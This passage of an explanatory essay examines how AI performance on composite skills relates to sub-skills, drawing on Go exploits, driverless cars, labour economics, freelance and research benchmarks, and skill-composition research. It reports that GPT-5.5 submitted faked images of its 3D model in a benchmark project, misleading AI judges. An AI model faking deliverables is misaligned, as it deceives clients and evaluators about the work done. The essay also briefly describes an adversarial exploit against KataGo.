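The defences made attacks harder and worked well against any fixed attack. But the program seemed to learn particular rings, while people see at once that the variations are the same idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that only meets its own style of play is unlikely to explore such positions. This gives some support to the objection that machines lack general intelligence, because the builders tried to teach the skill directly with many examples and the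 program still didn't learn it in the form an amateur would.

The results also show how an opponent changes the combination rule. Suppose a program's overall performance is a weighted average of its scores in different kinds of position. In ordinary play, the weights reflect how often each kind comes up, and ring positions hardly ever do. An opponent who can choose the kind of position will choose the one where the program scores lowest. This puts all the weight on that score, so the average equals the minimum, as under the weakest-link rule.

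For this to happen, the opponent has to know the weakness and be able to steer the game towards it. People had played against KataGo and studied with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before them. KataGo's developer, David Wu, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

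### Driving

A driverless car has no opponent looking for its weaknesses, so its average performance matters more. In 2017 Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst and the best human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than the human average, which puts them well past the middle of that range. This doesn't show that they are better than the best drivers, because the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

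This comes from the sub-skills Alexander named, such as fast reactions, and from attention that never lapses. The remaining trouble comes from unusual situations, such as freeway construction zones and police officers directing traffic.

The overall figure limits how badly the cars can do in such situations. Suppose unusual situations cause 1% of people's serious crashes. If the cars avoided every other serious crash, they could have five times as many as people in unusual situations and still have 95% fewer in total. If unusual situations caused 10% of people's serious crashes, the cars could have at most half as many in them as people do. So either these situations cause very few serious crashes, or the cars already get through them with less harm than people, even if they do so clumsily.

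A clumsy self-driving car is often safe because it can stop. A robotaxi that shuts down in a power cut may block a junction, but it is unlikely to kill anyone, and crash statistics don't count the people stuck behind it. A Go program, by contrast, has to respond even when it can't evaluate the position well.

Waymo, unlike KataGo, also has some choice over the conditions it faces. It decides which cities to serve and can suspend service when streets flood. This improves the cars' average performance, but it also makes their record weak evidence of how they would do on roads where they don't drive.

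### How long machines take to cross the human range

The human range is the span of performance between a beginner and the best human. AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to cross it in several activities. In chess, the first complete program played at about beginner level in 1957, 49 years before the rating crossover of 2006. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts Go programs above beginner level by 1987 and dates the end of the crossing to AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie, so the crossing took more than 30 years.

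In image classification, programs took only three years to go from beginner to trained human level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and a program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. The beginners were five project members and friends, whose median accuracy was 81%. The trained level was 94.9%, the score of the better of two people who had studied the categories. Programs passed the first level in 2012 and the second in 2015. Hardly anyone practises ImageNet, so the true human limit is probably higher, and programs would probably have taken longer to reach it.

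*AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses different cutoffs and gets four years for ImageNet and 18 years for limit poker, a form of the game with fixed bet sizes. The poker count starts from above-average play.

The article also describes how human and machine errors differed when a program first beat the human score on ImageNet. People's errors came mostly from failing to tell similar things apart, such as breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category existed. The program failed on pictures that required context or abstract understanding. Their overall scores were nearly the same, but they were good at different parts of the task, as expected under the composite-skill model.

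### Alexander's puzzle

Alexander's 2017 post started from a disagreement about these crossing times. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had argued that the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny, so AI should pass through the human range very quickly. In Grace's data, the crossing had taken decades. Uneven sub-skills could explain part of this, but Alexander was puzzled that they would average out within the human range so often.

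Several readers of Slate Star Codex replied that people compare themselves with machines only at tasks where both have a chance of winning, so nobody stages a contest in compiling spreadsheets. "Computer" was once a human job, and machines took it over so quickly that nobody graphed their progress.

This reply explains some of the pattern. Suppose machines cross the human range in 110 tasks over a century, and 100 of the crossings take a year each while ten take 50 years each. In a typical year, one quick crossing and five slow ones will be under way, so an observer will think slow crossings are normal. But as another reader objected, selection doesn't explain why any crossing takes so long. Selection also explains driving poorly, since engineers took up driving because it is useful, whether or not machines were close to human drivers in skill.

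The chess ratings suggest a simpler answer. Programs gained about 2,100 points between 1957 and 2006, or 43 a year. From 2006 to July 2020 the top rating rose from 2902 to 3558, or 47 a year. The early ratings are rough, but progress seems to have been about as fast inside the human range as above it. If the range is 2,000 points wide and programs gain 45 points a year, they will take more than four decades to cross it, however their strengths and weaknesses are balanced across sub-skills.

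That still leaves the question of why the range is so wide. Alexander considered three explanations besides uneven sub-skills:

- **Harmful mutations.** Grace suggested that people differ because each of us carries random genetic damage. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, so the width of the human range says little about how hard it is to reach. Alexander thought this left the huge gap between mice and people unexplained.
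- **Brains built for other things.** Perhaps people play chess by making a brain that evolved for other purposes imitate a chess computer, and differ mainly in how well they manage it. Alexander compared this to a child who builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks on a powerful gaming computer. His objection was driving, which uses the abilities we did evolve, such as recognising objects and moving around them, and where cars also seemed stuck in the human range. Waymo's later record weakens the claim that they were stuck, but the cars still needed years to get past the average driver.
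- **A very large human range.** People may be so far beyond other animals that the difference between an average person and Einstein is comparable to that between a mouse and an average person. Alexander thought this fitted the data best but found it hard to believe. His evidence was brain size. In a sample of 46 men it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and the smallest was about as far from a chimpanzee's as from the largest. Size is a weak guide to ability, as he admitted.

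Some readers proposed that machines stay near human level because people teach them. Grandmasters tuned the chess engines, and AlphaGo began with human games. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that started with only the rules, became superhuman at chess and Go within 24 hours. That supports the idea, but AlphaZero also relied on hardware and methods that had taken decades to develop. The time machines take to cross the range of human skill therefore depends on the pace of research as well as the width of the range.

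The debate about language models has the same ambiguity. If Yudkowsky's picture meant that AI would go from a dull person's level to a genius's in days, the models of 2025 were evidence against it, because many of them had been somewhere in between for a while. His defenders answered that the picture was about design, and that a weak model and a strong one have much the same architecture and training, just as two human brains have much the same structure. Both sides can be right, since a small improvement in design may take years to find.

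Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show fast progress but are inconclusive. METR's 50% time horizon grew about twelvefold in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, but it compares models only with skilled people, so it doesn't measure where they fall between a beginner and the best human. Models' abilities are also very uneven, at or near the top of the human range in some activities, or even above it, and still below the bottom in others.

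## From single tasks to whole jobs

An employer can buy a machine for part of a job and leave the rest to a person. So a machine that can do most of a job's tasks won't necessarily replace the worker, and a worker who stays may become more or less valuable.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The economists Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement*, "Every job is a bundle of tasks." A task here is a piece of work, such as reading a scan or answering a client's letter, and may draw on several sub-skills. Economists often take an occupation's tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and estimate the share that AI could help with. They call this share the occupation's *exposure*.

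Imas cites the best-known estimate, from 2023, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* It suggests that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by about 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks done by about 19%. A task counted as directly exposed if a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for it. Such figures concern only speed, although many people have read them as forecasts of job losses.

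Speeding up a task, automating it and replacing the worker have different effects. Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that fill 80% of a person's working week. The person still does every task, but the work now takes 60% of the week. If AI instead does those tasks without help, the person's remaining work takes 20% of the week. With the same AI, the firm can then keep everyone and produce five times as much, or keep a fifth of its staff and produce the same amount as before.

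### Why the remaining tasks can gain value

An exposure index adds up tasks, so it treats a job as if it followed a compensatory rule. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, use Kremer's multiplicative rule instead. Autor had already described the basic idea in a 2015 passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. He wrote that when machines make some steps of a process more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb add to this idea the worker's limited time.

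In their model, as Imas explains it, a job has n tasks, and the job's output is the product of the tasks' qualities. The worker has h hours, and a task that gets t of them has quality a × t, where a is the worker's productivity. Since the tasks are alike, the worker does best by dividing the time evenly, which gives each task a quality of q = ah/n.

The firm can rent machines that do k of the tasks at a fixed quality θ. The worker now spreads the same h hours over only n − k tasks, so the quality of each rises to ah/(n − k). Output becomes

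θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

This is more than before if

θ/q > (1 − k/n)^((n − k)/k)

With ten tasks, the right-hand side is 0.39 if machines take over one task, 0.50 if they take over five, and 0.77 if they take over nine. So a machine that does one task only 40% as well as the worker can still raise output, because the worker then does the other nine better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. If the machines are good enough, the worker's income can rise too, although the firm also has to pay for the machines.

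The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumption that quality grows in proportion to time. If a machine takes over one of ten tasks and does it as well as the worker did, output rises to 2.6 times its old level, which is hard to believe for most jobs. If quality can't exceed 1 and the worker already scores 0.95 on everything, doing the other nine tasks perfectly would raise output by only 59%. The mechanism should therefore matter most in jobs where people do bad work because they are short of time.

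### When this stops holding

The gain disappears if the machine's quality is too low, but it can also disappear when the machine works well. Imas describes a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten, but customers still want only ten a day in total, nine workers lose their jobs. If a lower price raises sales by a larger percentage than the price fell, the firm may hire more workers instead.

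The number of tasks in a job matters as well. A firm that spends $10 million to automate the last remaining task saves the worker's wage, but if it spends the same amount on one task and 19 others remain, it still needs the worker. Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants because long-haul trucking consists mostly of driving, while a consultant's job has perhaps seven or eight distinct tasks.

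Small freelance contracts are an extreme case, because a client who needs one document translated is buying a single task. The freelance platform Upwork acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. This fits the composite-skill model, though the market-wide decline may also have causes other than AI.

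Wages also depend on which tasks are left for people. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* illustrates Autor and Thompson's view with an accounting clerk. If software takes over the routine bookkeeping, the exceptions and difficult clients remain. Fewer people can do that work, so wages may rise while employment falls. If a machine takes over the hardest part of a job instead, more people qualify for the rest, and wages may fall while employment rises.

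Once machines can do every task, the argument no longer applies. Autor's (2026) lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, compare two simple economies. In the first, some tasks still require people, and the value of an extra worker grows as fast as total output. In the second, machines can do everything, so an extra worker is worth only the computing power the worker saves, and that value stays the same however much the economy grows.

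### Work products and whole projects

Two benchmarks measure how well AI does paid work. One of them, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), tests separate work products from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, and expert judges compare the models' work with theirs. In October 2025, *GDPval* reported that the best models were approaching the experts in quality and that scores were improving roughly linearly.

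Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, test AI on complete freelance projects, such as an architectural design, a video or a web app. The benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, together worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether it fails, meets the standard or exceeds it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that at least meet the standard. Scale Labs, part of the company that built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

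The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the scores from July 2026:

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects before the US government restricted access to it. If it had failed all the others, its rate would still be 14.6%.

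The two benchmarks cover different kinds of work, and the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of 3D modelling, video and audio. The gap between them therefore isn't a clean comparison of single tasks and whole jobs. Still, weak demand or slow organisations can't explain the failures on the Remote Labor Index, since its judges only ask whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

One skill that agents are still weak at is operating professional software and looking at the result as a client would. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the new scores, describes how the Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human judges with AI. The AI judges put GPT-5.5's rate at almost three times the real figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of its 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. The same weakness stops agents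 from noticing their own mistakes. METR's finding that time horizons are far shorter for visual computer use is further evidence of this weakness.

Small errors that add up could also explain much of the gap. If a project had ten independent parts and the agent got each right 83% of the time, it would complete only about 16% of projects, even though no skill was entirely missing.

### More code, slightly more software

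In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They studied three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, but the two groups had similar trends beforehand.

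The table shows a developer's output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. A *commit* is a saved set of changes. A *pull request* is a request for other developers to review changes and merge them into the project, and a *release* is a packaged version of the software.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
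| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, compared with about 40% and 10% with autocomplete alone. Better tools led to more releases, but the gap between growth in commits and growth in releases widened.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula that contains the report's three combination rules as special cases. With equal weights for code C and human effort R, it reads

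Y = (½C^ρ + ½R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The weakest-link rule corresponds to σ = 0, a multiplicative rule to σ = 1, and a simple average to an infinite σ. Their estimate is 0.25, which is much closer to the weakest link than to an average. If C and R both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

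On this reading, the bottleneck is human work, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. A missing AI skill may still be part of the cause, because developers could skip more human review if they trusted the AI's code or its own checks. The cause is also partly organisational. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues that organisations also allocate authority and settle conflicts, and that an AI that helps with this can't necessarily replace the people who do it. Someone has to decide that a version is ready and take the blame if it isn't. Counting releases may also understate the gain, since a release with twice as many new features still counts as one.

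Demand seems to matter too. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces studied. It's unclear whether the additional apps are bad or users haven't found them. If people have no time for more apps, a machine with every programming skill would run into the same limit.

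The way a company is organised can by itself delay automation for decades. Feigenbaum and Gross studied the American telephone company AT&T, where operators once made up more than half the workforce. Inventors developed mechanical call switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to automate only in the late 1910s and took most of the century to finish. Operators were involved in nearly everything else the company did, so AT&T first had to adapt both the business and the machines. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets.

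### Research without a verdict to aim at

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed most of these obstacles. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for computing, and web access. A researcher who had worked on the original paper then graded the agent's paper.

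The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing servers and produced complete manuscripts. Nine of the eleven team collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with hypotheses similar to those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. The grader called this conclusion "a huge leap".

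Both agents had AI reviewers, which caught many of the faults that the human graders later found. In fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents needed to redesign the study, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

A missing skill is the best explanation here. No customers or managers obstructed the agents, and although the human authors had spent months on their questions, the agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The paper's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, good judgement or the ability to abandon an early conclusion.

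The evidence is thin because it comes from two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written both. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their results don't show how a competent researcher new to the topic would have done in six days.

### The case that the gap is closing

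The strongest evidence is the rise of the best Remote Labor Index score from 2.5% to 16.1% in about nine months. If the success rates of a job's parts multiply, the score could keep rising quickly. In the example with ten independent parts, a score of 2.5% corresponds to a success rate of 69% on each part, and 16% to a rate of 83%. Another 14-point gain on each part, to 97%, would raise the completion rate to 74%. Steady progress on the parts can therefore leave the completion rate almost flat for years before it jumps.

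Progress on individual tasks seems steady. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI improved continuously across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas.

Firms' behaviour could make the change in whole jobs even more abrupt. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford, considers workers who learn from one task how to do another. Such workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, so automating the first few tasks adds little to output, while automating the rest adds much more. A reader of Imas's essay drew a similar conclusion from the O-ring model, that firms have little reason to automate a job with 20 tasks until only one task is left, when the incentive becomes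 very strong. Workers would become more and more valuable until they suddenly lost their jobs, so high wages today would be little help in predicting when that would happen.

Better use of existing models may also help. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent faulty work back for correction. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety thinks that, because of this, additional spending improved the work. The agents in the research study also had critics but didn't benefit much from them. One likely reason is that a freelance project comes with a brief, so a critic can point to a missing file or a wrong dimension, whereas the faults in the research lay in the choice of what to test.

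The new testing arrangement also makes the trend harder to interpret, because the jump reflects changes in the surrounding software as well as better models. Fable 5, which costs more to use, had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. Even a perfect score would leave parts of many jobs untested. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, so it doesn't test whether an agent would notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing.

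## Having the parts and putting them together

Every combination rule assumes that a machine with all the sub-skills can also do the activity. A cook who can boil eggs, make toast and brew coffee may still serve a bad breakfast because the toast is cold by the time the eggs are ready.

### Three ways to fail

Suppose someone asks a language model what a €40 restaurant bill comes to in dollars with a 15% tip. The model has to convert currencies and calculate percentages, and it can go wrong in three ways:

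- *A missing skill.* The model can't calculate percentages.
- *A combination failure.* It can do each calculation alone, but goes wrong when it has to use the result of one in the other.
- *A selection failure.* It gets the right answer when someone spells out the steps, but left to itself it forgets the tip.

A tester can tell these failures apart by asking for each calculation separately, then asking for both with instructions, then giving only the question. The difference matters because more practice at percentages won't fix a failure to choose the right calculations.

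Many tests tell the model which skills to use, so they can't detect failures to choose the right ones. There is evidence that such failures are common. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models examples of simple tasks and of a task that combined them. Success depended crucially on recognising the combination and matching each skill to the right step. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in mathematics where reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at problems they already knew how to solve. On less familiar problems, weak planning held them back. The research agents in the previous section may have had the same trouble when they answered criticism with caveats instead of a new design.

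### Is combining another sub-skill?

If a machine needs a further ability to combine its skills, an obvious response is to add that ability to the list of required skills. But something must then combine it with the others, and if that takes yet another skill, the list never ends.

The regress starts only if the ability to combine skills is one more skill of the same kind. A cook's ability to follow recipes isn't itself a recipe, so the cook doesn't need another recipe to connect it to the rest. Engineers have built systems like this. *Learning to Compose Skills* (2017) trained simple skills first, then a separate "composition function" that could reuse them in different combinations. In Pac-Man, a player has to collect food while avoiding ghosts. Earlier methods switched between the two skills, whereas this one learned to use both at once.

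If combining is added to the list of skills, however, a defender of the composite-skill model can always say that a machine with all the other skills failed because it lacked this one, and then no result could count against the model. That defence is fair only if researchers can measure combining separately from the skills it combines. The formula would also have to multiply by the combining skill rather than average it with the others, because a machine that can't combine anything can't do the activity at all.

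### Why a model can't have seen every combination

Testing whether a model can combine skills requires a combination that was not in its training text, which is hard to guarantee when that text is a large part of the internet. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) address this by arguing that there are too many possible combinations of skills for the training text to contain them all.

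Suppose language draws on 10,000 basic skills, which form about 4 × 10¹⁴ different sets of four. A trillion words of training text make ten billion passages of 100 words each. Even if every passage used ten skills, and so contained 210 sets of four, the whole text would cover at most 2 × 10¹² sets, or about half a percent of the total. A model that can handle a tenth of all sets must therefore be able to handle many that were not in its training text.

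Arora and Goyal also offer a theory of why this should happen as models grow:

1. Understanding a passage takes several skills, and the theory assumes that these come together at random. One of their examples is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, a grasp of "because", and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations. A multiple-choice question, such as "Who feared violence?", tests whether the model understood.
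2. A model's competence at a skill is the share of passages requiring that skill on which it answers correctly. Its competence at a pair of skills is the same share for passages that require both.
3. A model's error in predicting text has a floor, because writers can continue a sentence in many ways. The part above the floor roughly halves when the model and its training text both grow tenfold. The theory assumes that wrong answers to the questions fall along with it.
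4. Because skills are scattered at random over the passages, the wrong answers can't pile up on a large share of the skills. When the total falls, competence has to improve at most of them.
5. To get from single skills to pairs, the theory joins passages two by two and counts a double passage as wrong if either half is. This at most doubles the error rate. But a tenfold larger model makes half as many errors, so its error rate on double passages is no higher than the smaller model's was on single ones. The theory therefore guarantees the larger model the same competence at pairs that it guaranteed the smaller one at single skills. Another tenfold increase does the same for sets of four.

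The theory does not explain how a model combines skills. It assumes that error falls and counts a wrong answer against every skill the passage requires, so it doesn't have to define combination. It also applies only to text that resembles the training text, so it reveals little about the kind of unfamiliar situations that driverless cars handle poorly.

### The Skill-Mix test

Producing a combination of skills is harder than understanding one, and *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests production. It uses 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, each with an entry or listing in Wikipedia, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. Each question gives a model k random skills and one random topic, and the model must write a text of at most k − 1 sentences on that topic that shows all the skills. The text earns one point for each skill, plus one each for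 staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length. The test isn't easy for people, and the researchers needed more than seven minutes per question at k = 4.

The table shows how often models got full marks in at least one of three attempts, with GPT-4 as the grader. The harder version leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill if the text mentions it by name.

| k | GPT-4 | GPT-4, harder version | GPT-3.5-turbo | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |
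|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 4% | not tested |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of the combinations could have occurred in training. In a large public collection of web text with up to 50 billion sentences, each of the less common skills appears in at most 1.44% of sentences on average, and each topic in at most 0.22%. If skills occur independently, a given combination of five skills and a topic should appear about 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰ = 0.07 times. So at most 7% of the combinations should appear in the text, but GPT-4 succeeded at 12%. With six skills the figures are 0.1% and 8%, so nearly all the combinations it succeeded at were new.

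The argument has weak points. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the public collection is only a stand-in. The researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills, and the 8% figure represents at most about eight texts, since no more than 100 combinations were tested. But the gap at k = 6 is so wide that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion.

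The scores also fall faster than simple multiplication would predict. A success rate of 94% with two skills corresponds to 97% per skill, and at that rate GPT-4 would have got full marks on 83% of the six-skill questions, but it did so on only 29%. Each extra skill therefore made the others harder to show, as one would expect when six have to fit into five sentences.

### Long chains of steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Faith and Fate*. They gave models problems that require many exact steps, such as multiplying long numbers and solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

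Training didn't solve this. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems up to a certain size. It became almost perfect at problems of those sizes but failed at larger ones, even when they trained it to write out every step.

Most errors in the model's written steps came from carrying out a step correctly on a wrong number from earlier on. On one size of multiplication that had not been in the training, 82% of the correct final answers followed working that contained an error, which suggests that the model had partly memorised the answers. Problems it got right also tended to share more of their intermediate calculations with the training examples than problems it got wrong.

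This is more consistent with *Skill-Mix* than it looks. A text can contain a weak metaphor and still have a good red herring, but in multiplication a wrong digit ruins everything that depends on it. The collapse alone doesn't show that the model failed to combine skills, because errors compound. If three-digit multiplication took 20 steps, a model that got 97.4% of steps right would succeed 59% of the time, and at 100 steps it would succeed 7% of the time. Failure on larger problems after near-perfect training scores is better evidence that the model had learned something narrower than multiplication.

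Dziri and colleagues offered a proof that accuracy must collapse as chains of steps grow, but the result depends on how often a model recovers from a mistake. Suppose that at each step a model goes wrong with probability ε if it is on track, and recovers with probability c if it is not. Over a long chain, it will be on track a fraction c/(c + ε) of the time. With ε = 1% and no recovery, it would complete 500 steps without a mistake less than 1% of the time. With a 20% chance of recovery, it would be on track about 95% of the time, however long the chain.

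Newer systems check their work and run code, in line with Dziri and colleagues' suggestion to add planning and refinement methods. By 2026 the best agents could complete about half of the software tasks that take skilled people 12 hours. The results from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how long a chain of steps current systems can manage. But success still falls as tasks get longer, so recovery from errors is far from perfect.

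### Can training teach a model to combine?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They used an artificial task so that they knew exactly what the model had practised. Each skill was working out what one function does to a string of characters. The model first learned the functions one at a time. It was then rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for applying two in a row, and it learned to handle pairs it had not practised as well as longer chains. Training it to predict the text of the same examples had no such effect.

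The ability also carried over to a different task, although the model had learned that task's individual skills without ever practising combining them. This is the best evidence that combining skills is partly a sub-skill of its own, which researchers can measure separately.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on single functions alone made the model excellent at those functions, but it still couldn't combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics. After training on two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. If the success rate on those problems had been the product of the rates for each skill, the models would have solved nearly half of them.

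He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of practice. In one task, the model edits a list. A single-step problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A multi-step problem would go on to delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained two copies of a small model, one on single steps and the other on whole sequences, for the same number of rounds on problems of length 5 to 10, then tested both on lengths up to 30.

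The copy trained on whole sequences did better on sequences than the copy trained on single steps, and about as well on single steps. The single-step copy improved mainly on single steps, and when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions, it did little or no better than a model with no extra training. The gap between the copies was widest on a task with separate branches whose results the model had to merge at the end. Both copies were almost perfect at that task's single steps, but the single-step copy soon fell to nearly zero on the whole task.

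Two models that get 99% and 95% of steps right look similar on a test of single steps, but they would finish 74% and 21% of 30-step tasks, respectively. So some of the gap may come from small differences in the parts.

He and colleagues give a second reason. Suppose a model's error rate on single steps is ε and a chain has T steps. If the practice problems resemble the situations that come up within the chain, the chance of failure is at most Tε, which is 30% for 30 steps at an error rate of 1%. If some of those situations are ten times rarer in the practice problems than in the chain, the bound rises to 300%, which guarantees nothing. Switching between skills creates such situations, and merging branches creates some that single-step practice never includes. Going from whole chains to single steps is easier, because a model that gets the whole chain right must normally have got its first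 step right too.

Researchers agree less about whether a model needs to see worked combinations before reinforcement learning can help. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the model learned from examples of two-part algebra problems, and reinforcement learning then extended what it had learned to problems with three to five parts. Without the two-part examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. The paper notes that this result is in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues.

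One possible explanation is that a model can only learn from rewards it sometimes gets. A model that joins two parts correctly one time in ten will solve a five-part problem, which needs four joins, only once in 10,000 attempts. *Select and Improve* started reinforcement learning at three parts, whereas Yuan and colleagues started with simpler combinations. Earlier training may also matter. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 workshop paper by Abdulsalam and two co-authors, found that earlier training had to organise the basic steps into procedures that reinforcement learning could build on, and that exposure to the steps alone wasn't enough.

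Combining skills doesn't seem to be a single ability either. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers in a formula to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their models could use more numbers than in training and write formulas with structures they had not practised. But they learned formulas that split the work evenly sooner than long, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable at one kind of lopsided formula even when the number of levels was the same.

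So builders can train some of the ability to combine skills, and it transfers beyond the examples they used. That weakens the claim that a machine can do only what somebody trained it on directly. It doesn't settle what happens when the machine lacks one of the skills a task needs. When He and colleagues tested their models on tasks that also needed new skills, practice at combining helped only modestly.

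### Why composite abilities can appear suddenly

As with whole freelance projects, an ability that needs several parts can seem to arrive all at once even if every part improves smoothly. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image generators, has a simple formula for this. Suppose a model has a chance p of learning a given part in each round of training and never forgets it. After t rounds, the chance that it has learned one part is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ, and the chance that it has learned all n parts is

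P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 10% and ten parts, this gives:

| Rounds of training | One part | All ten parts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 20 | 88% | 27% |
| 30 | 96% | 65% |
| 40 | 99% | 86% |

Someone who tested only the full ability would see almost nothing for ten rounds, then a rapid rise from round 10 to round 30. Over those 20 rounds, the chance of knowing any given part goes from 65% to 96%.

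Some researchers think this kind of suddenness is an illusion created by the scoring. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) summarises the argument that performance improves gradually when the score counts wrong characters but jumps when it accepts only perfect answers. Arora and Goyal likewise prefer the term "slow emergence". This view is right about what happens inside the model, but the strict score is the one that matters for many activities, such as making a bank transfer, which a customer can't use if one of its ten digits is wrong.

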